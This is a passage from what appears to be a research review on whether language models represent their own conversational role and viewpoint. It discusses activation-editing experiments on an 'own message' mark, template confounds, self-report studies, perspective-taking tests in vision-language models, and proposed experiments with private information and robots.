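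Installation is more convincing evidence than removal. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from claiming its own message, and in MiMo and EXAONE even random removal closed a fair part of the gap. Making a model claim somebody else's message requires a more specific change, and random installation did not achieve this in any of the models. The evidence is weak for GLM-5.3-Flash, where installation closed only 9% of the gap, or 21% when Li and colleagues edited 64 directions per layer instead of eight.

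Li and colleagues also asked the models for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated numbers. Every model answered both questions correctly at least 93% of the time, with or without the edits. The mark therefore affects the answer to "who wrote this?" without affecting how well the model reads the message or calculates.

In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits had most of their effect in the first two-thirds of the layers, at the template's end-of-message tokens. The mark can still be decoded in the last third, but editing it there changed little.

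### A game that never asks who wrote what

A model might use the mark only when someone asks about authorship. Li and colleagues tested this with a game in which a setter thinks of a secret number and a guesser tries to guess it. One message reads "I'm the setter for this game" and gives the number of attempts. If this is the assistant's message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is the user's, the model should guess a number. The model has to work out whom "I" refers to without being asked who wrote the message.

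There were two versions of the rules. Li and colleagues edited a model only if it could already play properly and answer a control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed because they acted as the setter nearly every time, even when the user had claimed that role. The other four models provided nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and rules. Testing both removal and installation in each combination made 18 tests.

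Thirteen of the 18 edits changed the model's role in the predicted direction, and the other five had no effect. The largest effect was in gpt-oss-120b, which acted as the setter in all of its games before removal and in none afterwards. In gpt-oss-20b, installation made the model act as the setter in 56% or 72% of the games in which the user was the setter, depending on the rules. Random edits changed the share by at most 2 percentage points.

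Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B kept acting as the setter after removal, though installation had some effect. With reasoning, removal had some effect and installation had none. Li and colleagues never edited the message header, which contains the role name, so the model may have recovered the role from there.

There is strong evidence that gpt-oss-20b, at least, uses the mark, because each edit changed both the answer about authorship and the role in the game. The game also shows why the mark could matter in an ordinary chat, where a model has to work out who "I" and "you" refer to in nearly every message.

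### Formatting that only assistant messages have

The three versions of a text should differ only in the name of the role, but many chat templates also add tokens to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block, a pair of tags with nothing between them, before the text of each earlier assistant message. The mark could therefore be a response to these extra tokens.

Li and colleagues' list of templates makes this a serious worry. At least 11 of the 25 templates add tokens before the assistant's text. Ten of the 11 models that use them have the mark, including all seven that recognise their own messages. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B adds a token after the text, and that model's mark appears only after the text. A formatting effect would produce this pattern, because a token can't influence the activations of earlier tokens. However, the templates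 for two OLMo-2 models also add a token after the text, and neither model has the mark.

Li and colleagues removed the empty block from Qwen3.8-27B. Without reasoning, the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and only nine of the 64 layers still marked the text, all in the first fifth of the model. With reasoning, 51 layers still marked the text, and the model still attributed 63% of its own messages to itself, compared with 97% in the edited-model experiment before any edits.

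Removing the block may also have made the message unusual for a model that had learned to expect it. In deployment, such a block helps the template mark the assistant's role, so relying on it would not be a mistake. But the result is less general, because recognition could depend on a detail that a developer might change for unrelated reasons.

In the gpt-oss models, Li and colleagues kept the extra tokens but prevented later tokens from attending to them. The smaller model's rate of claiming its own messages fell from 77% to 61%, and the larger one's from 97% to 94%. Removing the mark then eliminated the remaining claims. These two models can evidently identify their own messages in other ways.

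Li and colleagues offer two further replies. The first is that installing the mark makes a model claim a user message as its own, even though the message contains none of the extra formatting. But the installed values come from an assistant version that did contain the formatting, so they could partly reflect it. Installation shows that the model uses the mark, but not what produced it.

Their second, stronger reply is that two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark even though their templates add nothing to assistant messages. But neither model recognises its own messages, so these models are evidence only for the mark.

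Gemma-4-31B's template adds nothing either, and the model had no mark when the text opened the conversation. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asks for a short description before the text appears. In that version, Gemma had the mark just before its reply at 40 of 60 layers, and it recognised its own messages without reasoning. So recognition does not always require extra formatting, though formatting probably contributes much to the results for the 25 models.

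One control would be to put an empty reasoning block in the user's message. If Qwen3.8-27B then identified the message as its own, the mark would depend more on the formatting than on the role.

### Text that the model did not write

The models wrote none of the 150 texts, so the experiment can't show whether they recognise their own writing. Li and colleagues reply that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is the conversation, in which the template assigns each message to a speaker. That is a good reason to study the assigned role, but a model might also recognise text it wrote.

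*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) separated the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of whose message it was presented as. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Each answer appeared as an assistant message, as a user message and without a chat template. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probabilities over many. Entropy was lowest for the model's own answers in all three formats, and the assistant format lowered it further. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, entropy was not clearly lower for its own answers, and the format had only a modest effect.

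A model's own text could be easier for any reader to predict, so G. and Lindsey repeated the test with five models, each reading the answers of all five. Every model was most certain when it read its own answers. Authorship and role therefore have separate effects, and Li and colleagues' test measures only the effect of role.

A model can also fail to recognise text that it wrote in another character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries. It gave "me" a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. But it gave only 5% to summaries it had written in the character of a pirate, and 89% to those it had written as a librarian. The model seems to judge whether a text sounds like the assistant rather than whether it wrote the text.

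When the model played another character, such as a pirate or a dragon, whether it claimed a summary depended on how predictable the text was for that character relative to the assistant. G. tried 22 other characters as the baseline in place of the assistant, and none worked as consistently for the most distinctive characters. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it suggests a second sense in which a text can be "the model's own". The recognition G. studied applies to text that sounds like the assistant, no matter whose message it is in, whereas Li and colleagues' mark applies even to a ledger entry someone else wrote, provided it is in an assistant message.

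### Does newer training produce the mark?

The mark seems to conflict with *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows study of personality traits. *Slot Machines* found no slot in Qwen3-32B that always belonged to the assistant. Li and colleagues did not test that model, but they found a similar division among its successors. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, do not.

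They conjecture that the mark forms when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from everything else. For example, a model learning to work as an agent receives the results of its tools alongside a record of its own earlier actions, and does badly if it confuses the two.

The Qwen comparison is less clear evidence for this than it seems, because Qwen3.8-27B also has a different template. Its template adds an empty block to assistant messages, while the two older models' templates add nothing. Without the empty block and without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B has the mark at nine early layers, which is similar to Qwen3.5-27B (13) and Qwen3.6-27B (six). The template could therefore account for the difference at early layers.

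Extra formatting can't explain the results with reasoning, where none of the three models had any. Qwen3.8-27B still claimed 63% of its own messages, compared with 2% for Qwen3.5-27B and none for Qwen3.6-27B. Something else must have changed between the versions, most likely the training, but it is unknown whether that was training as an agent.

That kind of training is probably not the only way to produce a mark. Microsoft released phi-4 before Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, and phi-4 has the mark at 35 of its 40 layers. G. and Lindsey's comparison of OLMo-3-32B's training stages also suggests that a related effect begins earlier in training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, OLMo-3 read its own text with more certainty than other models' text, but only in assistant messages. Training on preferred answers extended the effect to the other formats,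 and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was therefore enough to link recognition to the assistant role, although G. and Lindsey measured certainty, not Li and colleagues' mark.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because a probe for traits can miss a mark that is the same for every trait. The mark on the text itself can't be a code for "same speaker", because the author of a message is always the current speaker while the model reads it. A mark that appears only just before the reply, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, could be such a code. Running Li and colleagues' test on Qwen3-32B would show whether the models differ or only the methods do.

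### What the mark leaves out

The mark indicates whether a text is in the model's message or the user's, but not what the author sees or believes. In Qwen3.8-27B, it points in much the same direction for every text, with an average cosine similarity above 0.76 at every layer. The part of the mark that all the texts share can't specify what any one of them claims.

In the flu chat, the assistant might write "You think antibiotics cure flu." The sentence would have the mark because it is in the assistant's message, although the belief is the user's. Similarly, if a user writes that a jar is on the left, that is a user message whichever side of the table they are sitting on. A model needs more information than who sent the message to represent either viewpoint.

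A message's role can still affect what a model does with a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put an error such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. They then repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The largest increase for each of these ten combinations was between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the error in its own reasoning, but rejected it 60% of the time when a user message repeated it.

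This changes more than the role, because it also adds an extra copy of the claim near the instruction to check. Chen and colleagues found that, in one model, setting the copy apart and labelling its role each contributed to the effect. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Role therefore seems to have affected whether they objected to the claim more than whether they could tell it was wrong.

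### What models say about themselves

Asking a model about its own viewpoint would be simpler, but the answer depends heavily on the chat template. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight small models prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" With the template, 53% of the replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" and 1% claimed feelings or similar experiences. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. Adding a single direction to the activations of three models restored the disclaimers. The control, a random direction, had little effect in two of these models but failed in the third, a Qwen model, where it lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points.

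The way models write about themselves and others also changes during training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, through its training stages. At the end of pretraining, the average log-probability of sentences such as "I feel anxious today" was 0.15 higher than that of matched sentences about someone or something else. It was 0.36 lower after supervised fine-tuning and 0.22 lower in the finished model. Šekrst does not treat this reversal as evidence for or against a self-model. The training data shifted in the same direction overall, but the shifts for individual sentences did not match those in the model.

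Even a model's predictions about its own behaviour may not be specifically about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' predictions of how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer barely correlated with what they did (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). A statement in the model's own message can therefore begin with "I" and still describe AI systems in general.

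The mark also does not settle what "I" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on different answers to that question. Before this training, the models judged an identical copy of themselves to be "me" in fewer than 1% of responses. The figure was 70% when they were trained to identify as their weights, and 0% when they were trained to identify as a single running process.

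## Viewpoints in pictures and the missing shared sensory frame

No one in the chat experiments viewed a scene from a particular position. Pictures restore part of the avatar experiment's setup, because they show a scene from one position and can include someone who sees it from another. Several groups tested models on such pictures in 2026, mostly by scoring answers and rarely by examining activations.

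### Shifting and rotating the frame

Suppose an observer at (0, 0) and another person at (0, 4) stand facing each other on a floor grid. A ball lies at (1, 2), one step to the observer's right and two steps ahead.

Subtracting the other person's position from the ball's gives (1, 2) − (0, 4) = (1, −2), which is where the ball is relative to that person, but still in the observer's directions. The other person faces the opposite way, and rotating by half a turn to match flips both signs, giving (−1, 2). For them, the ball is one step to the left and two steps ahead.

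In general, for a person at *p* who has turned anticlockwise from the observer's heading by the angle θ, an object at *q* has the coordinates

$$q' = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}(q - p)$$

A shortcut is to swap left and right whenever the other person faces you. This gives the correct answer above without any shift or rotation, but it fails if the person moves two steps sideways to (2, 4), because the ball is then on the right for both people.

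An experimenter can use such positions to make the two answers independent:

| Other person at | Ball at | Side for the observer | Side for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (1, 2) | Right | Left |
| (0, 4) | (−1, 2) | Left | Right |
| (2, 4) | (1, 2) | Right | Right |
| (−2, 4) | (−1, 2) | Left | Left |

Using only the first two rows would create the same problem as a user who is always wrong, because one side is always the opposite of the other. With all four rows, a probe for one side scores 50% on the other.

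In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw the other person's frame on the picture, as arrows for front, left and up, and then answer from the marked picture. Accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on questions about the viewpoint of someone or something in the scene, and from 45% to 56% for imagined viewpoints. Rotating the arrows by 90 degrees lowered overall accuracy from 58% to 54%, so the model used the arrows, but not heavily. A version that never saw arrows reached 57%. Most of the overall gain therefore seems to come from the training, and it's unclear what that training changed inside the model.

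### The monkey behind the card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on a set of pictures called FlipSet. Each picture shows a card printed with a few characters, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The model picks one of four options for what the monkey sees: the string turned by 180 degrees ("18"), which is correct, the string as the camera shows it ("81"), a similar-looking string ("78") or an unrelated one ("87"). The models averaged 9% correct and the best reached 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

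Most of their answers repeated the camera's view. The share is given as roughly three quarters of errors in the abstract, but as 75.9% of all answers in the results section. The second version must be right, because that figure and the other categories, including correct answers, add up to 100%. Answers that repeated the camera's view therefore made up 83% of errors (75.9 out of 91.0).

Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks. The models recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's 90% of the time, but they scored only 26%, about the level of guessing, when rotating the string with no monkey involved. On the full task they scored 10%. The researchers conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them, although on average the models showed almost no ability to rotate the string. The 10% score is still strikingly low, because a model that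 knows the views differ could rule out the camera's string and score 33% by guessing among the other three options.

The geometry of the task is questionable, however. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the card stands upright with its front to the camera, and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would see a blank card or, if the print showed through, a mirror image, in which "q" becomes "p". In the answer key, "q" instead becomes "b", as if the card lay flat on the floor between the monkey and the camera. When one model answered "p", the researchers counted it as an error.

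Mirror images can't explain the models' low accuracy, which would reach only 17% even if every similar-looking string they chose was a mirror image. But the options don't include "nothing", so some models may have chosen what is printed on the card instead. One model's reasoning was that the monkey is looking at the back, "but the number doesn't change." The bias towards the camera also appears outside FlipSet. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a test of 43 models that found a strong bias of this kind, while people scored 91%.

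### Turning figures and hidden blocks

Prunty and colleagues avoided the problem with the card by showing a room from above, with a numeral or letter on the floor and a figure who could face in any direction. They tested four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini correctly named the symbol as the figure would see it 82% of the time when the figure faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but only 7% of the time when the figure faced roughly the opposite way.

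The reasoning model o4-mini had a different pattern, scoring 45% when the two directions were similar and 57% when they were nearly opposite, but only 28% and 32% in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect that it used a mirroring rule like the shortcut above, which doesn't help when somebody stands side-on. People answer accurately at every angle but take longer as the angle grows, which suggests that they perform something like the rotation.

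Their other test was a version of the Director Task, which psychologists developed to study how people follow instructions from someone who sees less than they do. The model sees a grid of shelves, and a director on the far side asks for an item, such as the topmost red book. Some compartments have a solid back that blocks the director's view, so the director can't be referring to anything in them. When requests specified an item by its position, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time if the director could see every matching item, and 37% if a solid back hid one.

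Prunty and colleagues also gave the models this task as a grid of typed characters, but did not do so for the task with the figure. Accuracy was higher than with pictures, but the same conditions remained difficult. Poor vision therefore explains only part of the failure.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine newer models a simpler scene, in which a partition hides one of three blocks from the director. The models answered without first reasoning in writing. They correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71% of the time. But when the director asked for, say, the largest block, they moved the correct one only 12% of the time and the hidden one 78%. Seven models got none of the 12 scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got them all. Seven of the nine, including six that had scored 0 or 1, were also tested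 without the partition. Each chose correctly in all 12 scenes, so they could evidently see the blocks and follow the instruction.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking about the director's view can itself make models choose the hidden block more often. In this version of the task, GPT-5.6 Terra chose it in 4% of replies when it received only the director's request, and in 92% when the researchers also asked which blocks the director could see. Six GPT models showed the effect, with increases of 12 to 88 percentage points, although they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. Such errors therefore don't necessarily mean that the models know what the director sees and fail to use it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, asking the same question first had made correct moves more common.

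Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose the hidden block in 334 replies after this question. In 318 of them, its written reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see. The model often took "the largest block" to mean the largest of all the blocks, which may explain these choices. When Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but still chose the hidden block.

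These models inferred the director's view but did not use it, because they interpreted the request as not depending on it. A wrong choice in the Director Task is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a separate representation of the director's view, since the prompts are ambiguous enough to cause the error even in a model that has one.

### Teaching a model which way a person faces

Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, examined the internals of the 13-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5. They showed the model a figure with a cube and a sphere and asked about left and right from the figure's viewpoint. The model was right whenever the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera and wrong whenever it faced the opposite way.

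They then added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and trained it to write them before answering. One set, which they call embodiment tokens, gives the positions of the figure's shoulders and hips and the direction in which the body faces. The other set, rotation tokens, gives the position and heading of each object. On figures facing the opposite way, accuracy rose from 0% to at least 95% with embodiment tokens and to 80% with rotation tokens. (The paper's text puts the second gain at 30 points, which conflicts with its own table.)

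Leonard and Murray argue that a model needs such dedicated tokens to overcome the bias completely, but their controls support a weaker claim. Models trained to write the same information in ordinary words reached 85% and 80%, and on photographs of real scenes, words sometimes worked better than tokens. The main test also apparently used only about ten pictures of each kind.

The tokens also don't show that the model learned to shift and rotate a frame. With embodiment tokens, it learned to tell from the order of the shoulders whether a person faces towards the camera or away. That and the rule "if towards, swap left and right" are enough to answer most such questions. Testing the model with a figure standing off to one side, like the person at (2, 4), would expose this shortcut.

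Leonard and Murray compared each unit's activation between pictures in which the figure faced the same way as the camera and pictures in which it faced the opposite way. Even before training, some units responded differently to the two kinds of picture, and their activation changed gradually with the figure's angle. Training increased the number of these units. If they do carry the figure's orientation, the untrained model had the information but did not use it to answer.

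The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers counted a unit if its difference was significant at p < 0.05, and they mention no correction for testing thousands of units. In a layer of 5,000 units, about 250 would pass by chance. They also didn't edit any activations, so we don't know whether the units affect the answer, even after training. A unit that tracks which way a figure faces represents a fact about the figure as the camera sees it, and needn't represent how the room looks to the figure.

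This analysis is the closest thing in the picture studies to a brain-imaging contrast. But every question was about the figure's viewpoint, so the analysis compares two orientations of the figure rather than one's own viewpoint with another's.

### How the newest models do

The newest models still make mistakes with pictures, though many of the older results no longer apply to them. In Guo and colleagues' scenes, GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in simulated homes. On questions that required switching to another viewpoint, such as telling left from right, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84%, GPT-6 Astra 77% and Claude Opus 5.5 56%.

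On a sample of 20 of these questions, Astra's score rose from 75% to 100% when the researchers also supplied the layout and the camera's position as text. The text reduces each question to the arithmetic at the start of this section, which Astra can evidently do. Its errors come mostly from misreading positions and directions in the picture.

Other tests show that the visual problem remains large. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether people and models can find which of four views of a scene contradicts the others. People succeeded 83% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 40%. The model found 92% of the contradictions that involved a swap but only 7% of those that involved a rotation.

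Text alone can also describe a viewpoint. In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) gave models written descriptions of rooms and asked, for example, what would be on somebody's left. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 86% of the 117 questions about changing perspective, while seven smaller models scored between 31% and 66%. In one kind of scene, a person lies on their back with their head to the north, so their left is east. Models often answered west, which would be correct for someone standing and facing north.

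Jiang and colleagues conclude that models handle fixed directions such as north well but fail when they have to take an egocentric view. Their data support this less well than they seem to. The set of descriptions labelled egocentric has only 46 questions, none of which requires a change of perspective. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86% on the other two sets, which is hard to call a failure.

### Two positions in one scene

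If a future model passed all these tests, and researchers found that its activations for the camera's view clearly differed from those for the director's, that would be good evidence of separate spatial viewpoints. It would not show that the model separates *its own* viewpoint from its user's, because a chat differs from a scanner experiment.

In the avatar experiment, self and other are two positions in one visible scene, so the experimenter can change which position the participant answers from by changing only the question.

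In a text chat, neither the user nor the model has a position in space, and both have the same transcript. The model has no second view of it to work out, so a spatial contrast has nothing to measure.

Adding a picture doesn't give the model and the user a shared sensory frame, because a photograph shows the scene from the camera's position. If a user uploads a holiday photo that a friend took of them, the camera was where the friend stood, the user is in the picture facing the opposite way, and the model had no position in the scene. Researchers who call it an egocentric error when a model answers from the camera's view are assuming that the camera's position is the model's own.

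The experimenters use words to assign the picture's viewpoint to the model. Prunty and colleagues tell the model that the shelves are in front of it and that the picture is "from your point of view". Guo and colleagues tell it that the picture shows the table "from where you are sitting." Human participants in a scanner don't need to be told this, because they feel located in a body and see the view through their own eyes.

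An experimenter could test the assignment by keeping the picture fixed and changing the sentence that assigns the model's place, so that it places the model behind the camera in one condition and in the director's chair in the other. If a signature stays with the camera in both conditions, it marks the picture's viewpoint. If it moves to the chair, the model represents a place as its own, at least for the length of the conversation.

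### What still differs between model and user

Without a shared scene, the model and the user can differ in other ways, apart from what they believe:

| Difference | The model | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Writes the assistant's messages | Writes the user's messages |
| Private information | Has the system prompt and its hidden reasoning | Usually sees neither |
| Surroundings | Has only what the user describes or photographs | Sees the room they are in |

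Private information is the best substitute for the spatial contrast. The model can see a code in the system prompt that the user can't, just as a participant can see a ball behind the avatar that the avatar can't. A researcher could adapt the avatar counting task by asking the model "How many of the codes do you know?" and "How many does the user know?"

This version can avoid the flaw in the original, where the avatar never saw more balls than the participant. The conversation contains one code that both the model and the user know. A coin toss decides whether the system prompt adds a code that only the model knows. Another toss decides whether the prompt mentions that the user holds a card with one more code, without revealing that code. The model and the user then each know one or two codes, equally often and independently of each other. In some trials, the system prompt should also state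 that the user has read the prompt, so that a code's location in the text doesn't indicate who knows it.

If a probe could recover both counts, and editing one left the other unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model tracks what each party has access to. But this would correspond only to Level 1 perspective-taking, which concerns whether someone can see a thing. Level 2, which concerns how the thing looks to them, has almost no equivalent in text. The closest may be the difference between the letters the user sees and the tokens the model receives, though rotation can't convert one into the other.

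The user's surroundings are a weaker substitute, because the model has no view of its own to compare with the user's. When a user writes that the red cable is on the left, the model can represent the user's view of the cables, but it doesn't see them itself.

### Can a role do the work of a place?

A defender of the comparison could reply that a viewpoint doesn't have to be spatial. On this view, the important feature of one's own viewpoint is that it determines what words like "here", "left" and "mine" refer to. Conversational role does the same for "I" and "you", and some models use the self-index to identify whom "I" refers to. Swapping "I" and "you" would then correspond to rotating the frame.

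This reply is good, but limited. A model without a body or a camera can still answer the question "whose is this?", because a role identifies the owner as well as a place could.

A person's place in a scene also determines what they can see, whereas we can know that the user wrote a message without knowing whether they have seen the system prompt. Moving to another place changes how nearly everything in the scene is arranged, while a change of role affects only a few words and leaves a sentence like "Antibiotics cure flu" with the same meaning. People can also imagine the view from an empty chair, but a conversation has no unoccupied role to imagine.

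A signature of role in a language model may be a real form of self-representation, but it isn't a counterpart of the precuneus result. In the avatar experiment, the experimenter always asked and the participant always answered, whichever viewpoint the question was about, so the subtraction would have removed any brain activity related to role.

### Robots and agents with cameras

A robot shares a physical scene with the people it works with. Its camera is in the same room, and its view changes when it moves. Language models can now steer such robots, at least in simulation. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra following written directions past landmarks with a single camera, while the earlier systems in the comparison used panoramas. In *EgoPathBench* (2026), however, Astra found a successful path in 41.7% of scenes on the simpler version of a route-planning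 task and 10.0% on the version that accounts for the robot's body. On a sample of ten of the harder questions, the human reference did no better than Astra.

In Yin and colleagues' test, the model receives what one agent's camera recorded as it explored a home, including glimpses of a second agent who has explored different parts of it. The second agent might ask for "the book on the table" when the first has seen four books and the second only two. The model has to work out which book the second agent could mean.

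Some of Astra's errors look like a failure to separate what one agent knows from what the other knows. In one task, the first agent secretly watches the second inspect cabinets, and the model must identify which cabinets the second agent believes the first knows to be empty. The correct answer in such cases is none. On five questions, Astra consistently listed cabinets, as if the second agent knew what the first had seen. It stopped making this error when it received a written record of everyone's positions and actions, so it may just have misjudged from the video who could see whom.

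In another case, Astra correctly predicted which of two cabinets the partner would go to. But when asked for a plan in which each agent should fetch a different object, it chose the same cabinet in both versions of the scene, and in one version that was the cabinet the partner would go to. This is only one constructed example.

Robots therefore remove the objection about the missing scene, but they don't fully settle whose viewpoint the camera shows. In Yin and colleagues' test, the model only watches recordings, and a recording from its "own" agent is the same kind of input as one from any other agent. When a model steers a robot, the camera is the model's own only in that the pictures change in response to its commands.

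An experimenter could test whether a signature tracks a camera's position or the model's own viewpoint by changing which robot the model steers. Two robots would stand at (0, 0) and (0, 4), facing each other, with a ball at (1, 2). The model would receive pictures from both cameras throughout, but would steer only the robot at (0, 0) for the first half and only the other robot for the second. A signature of a camera's position should stay with that camera, while a signature of the model's own viewpoint should switch to the robot it now steers, so that the ball goes from one step to "my" right to one step to "my" left.
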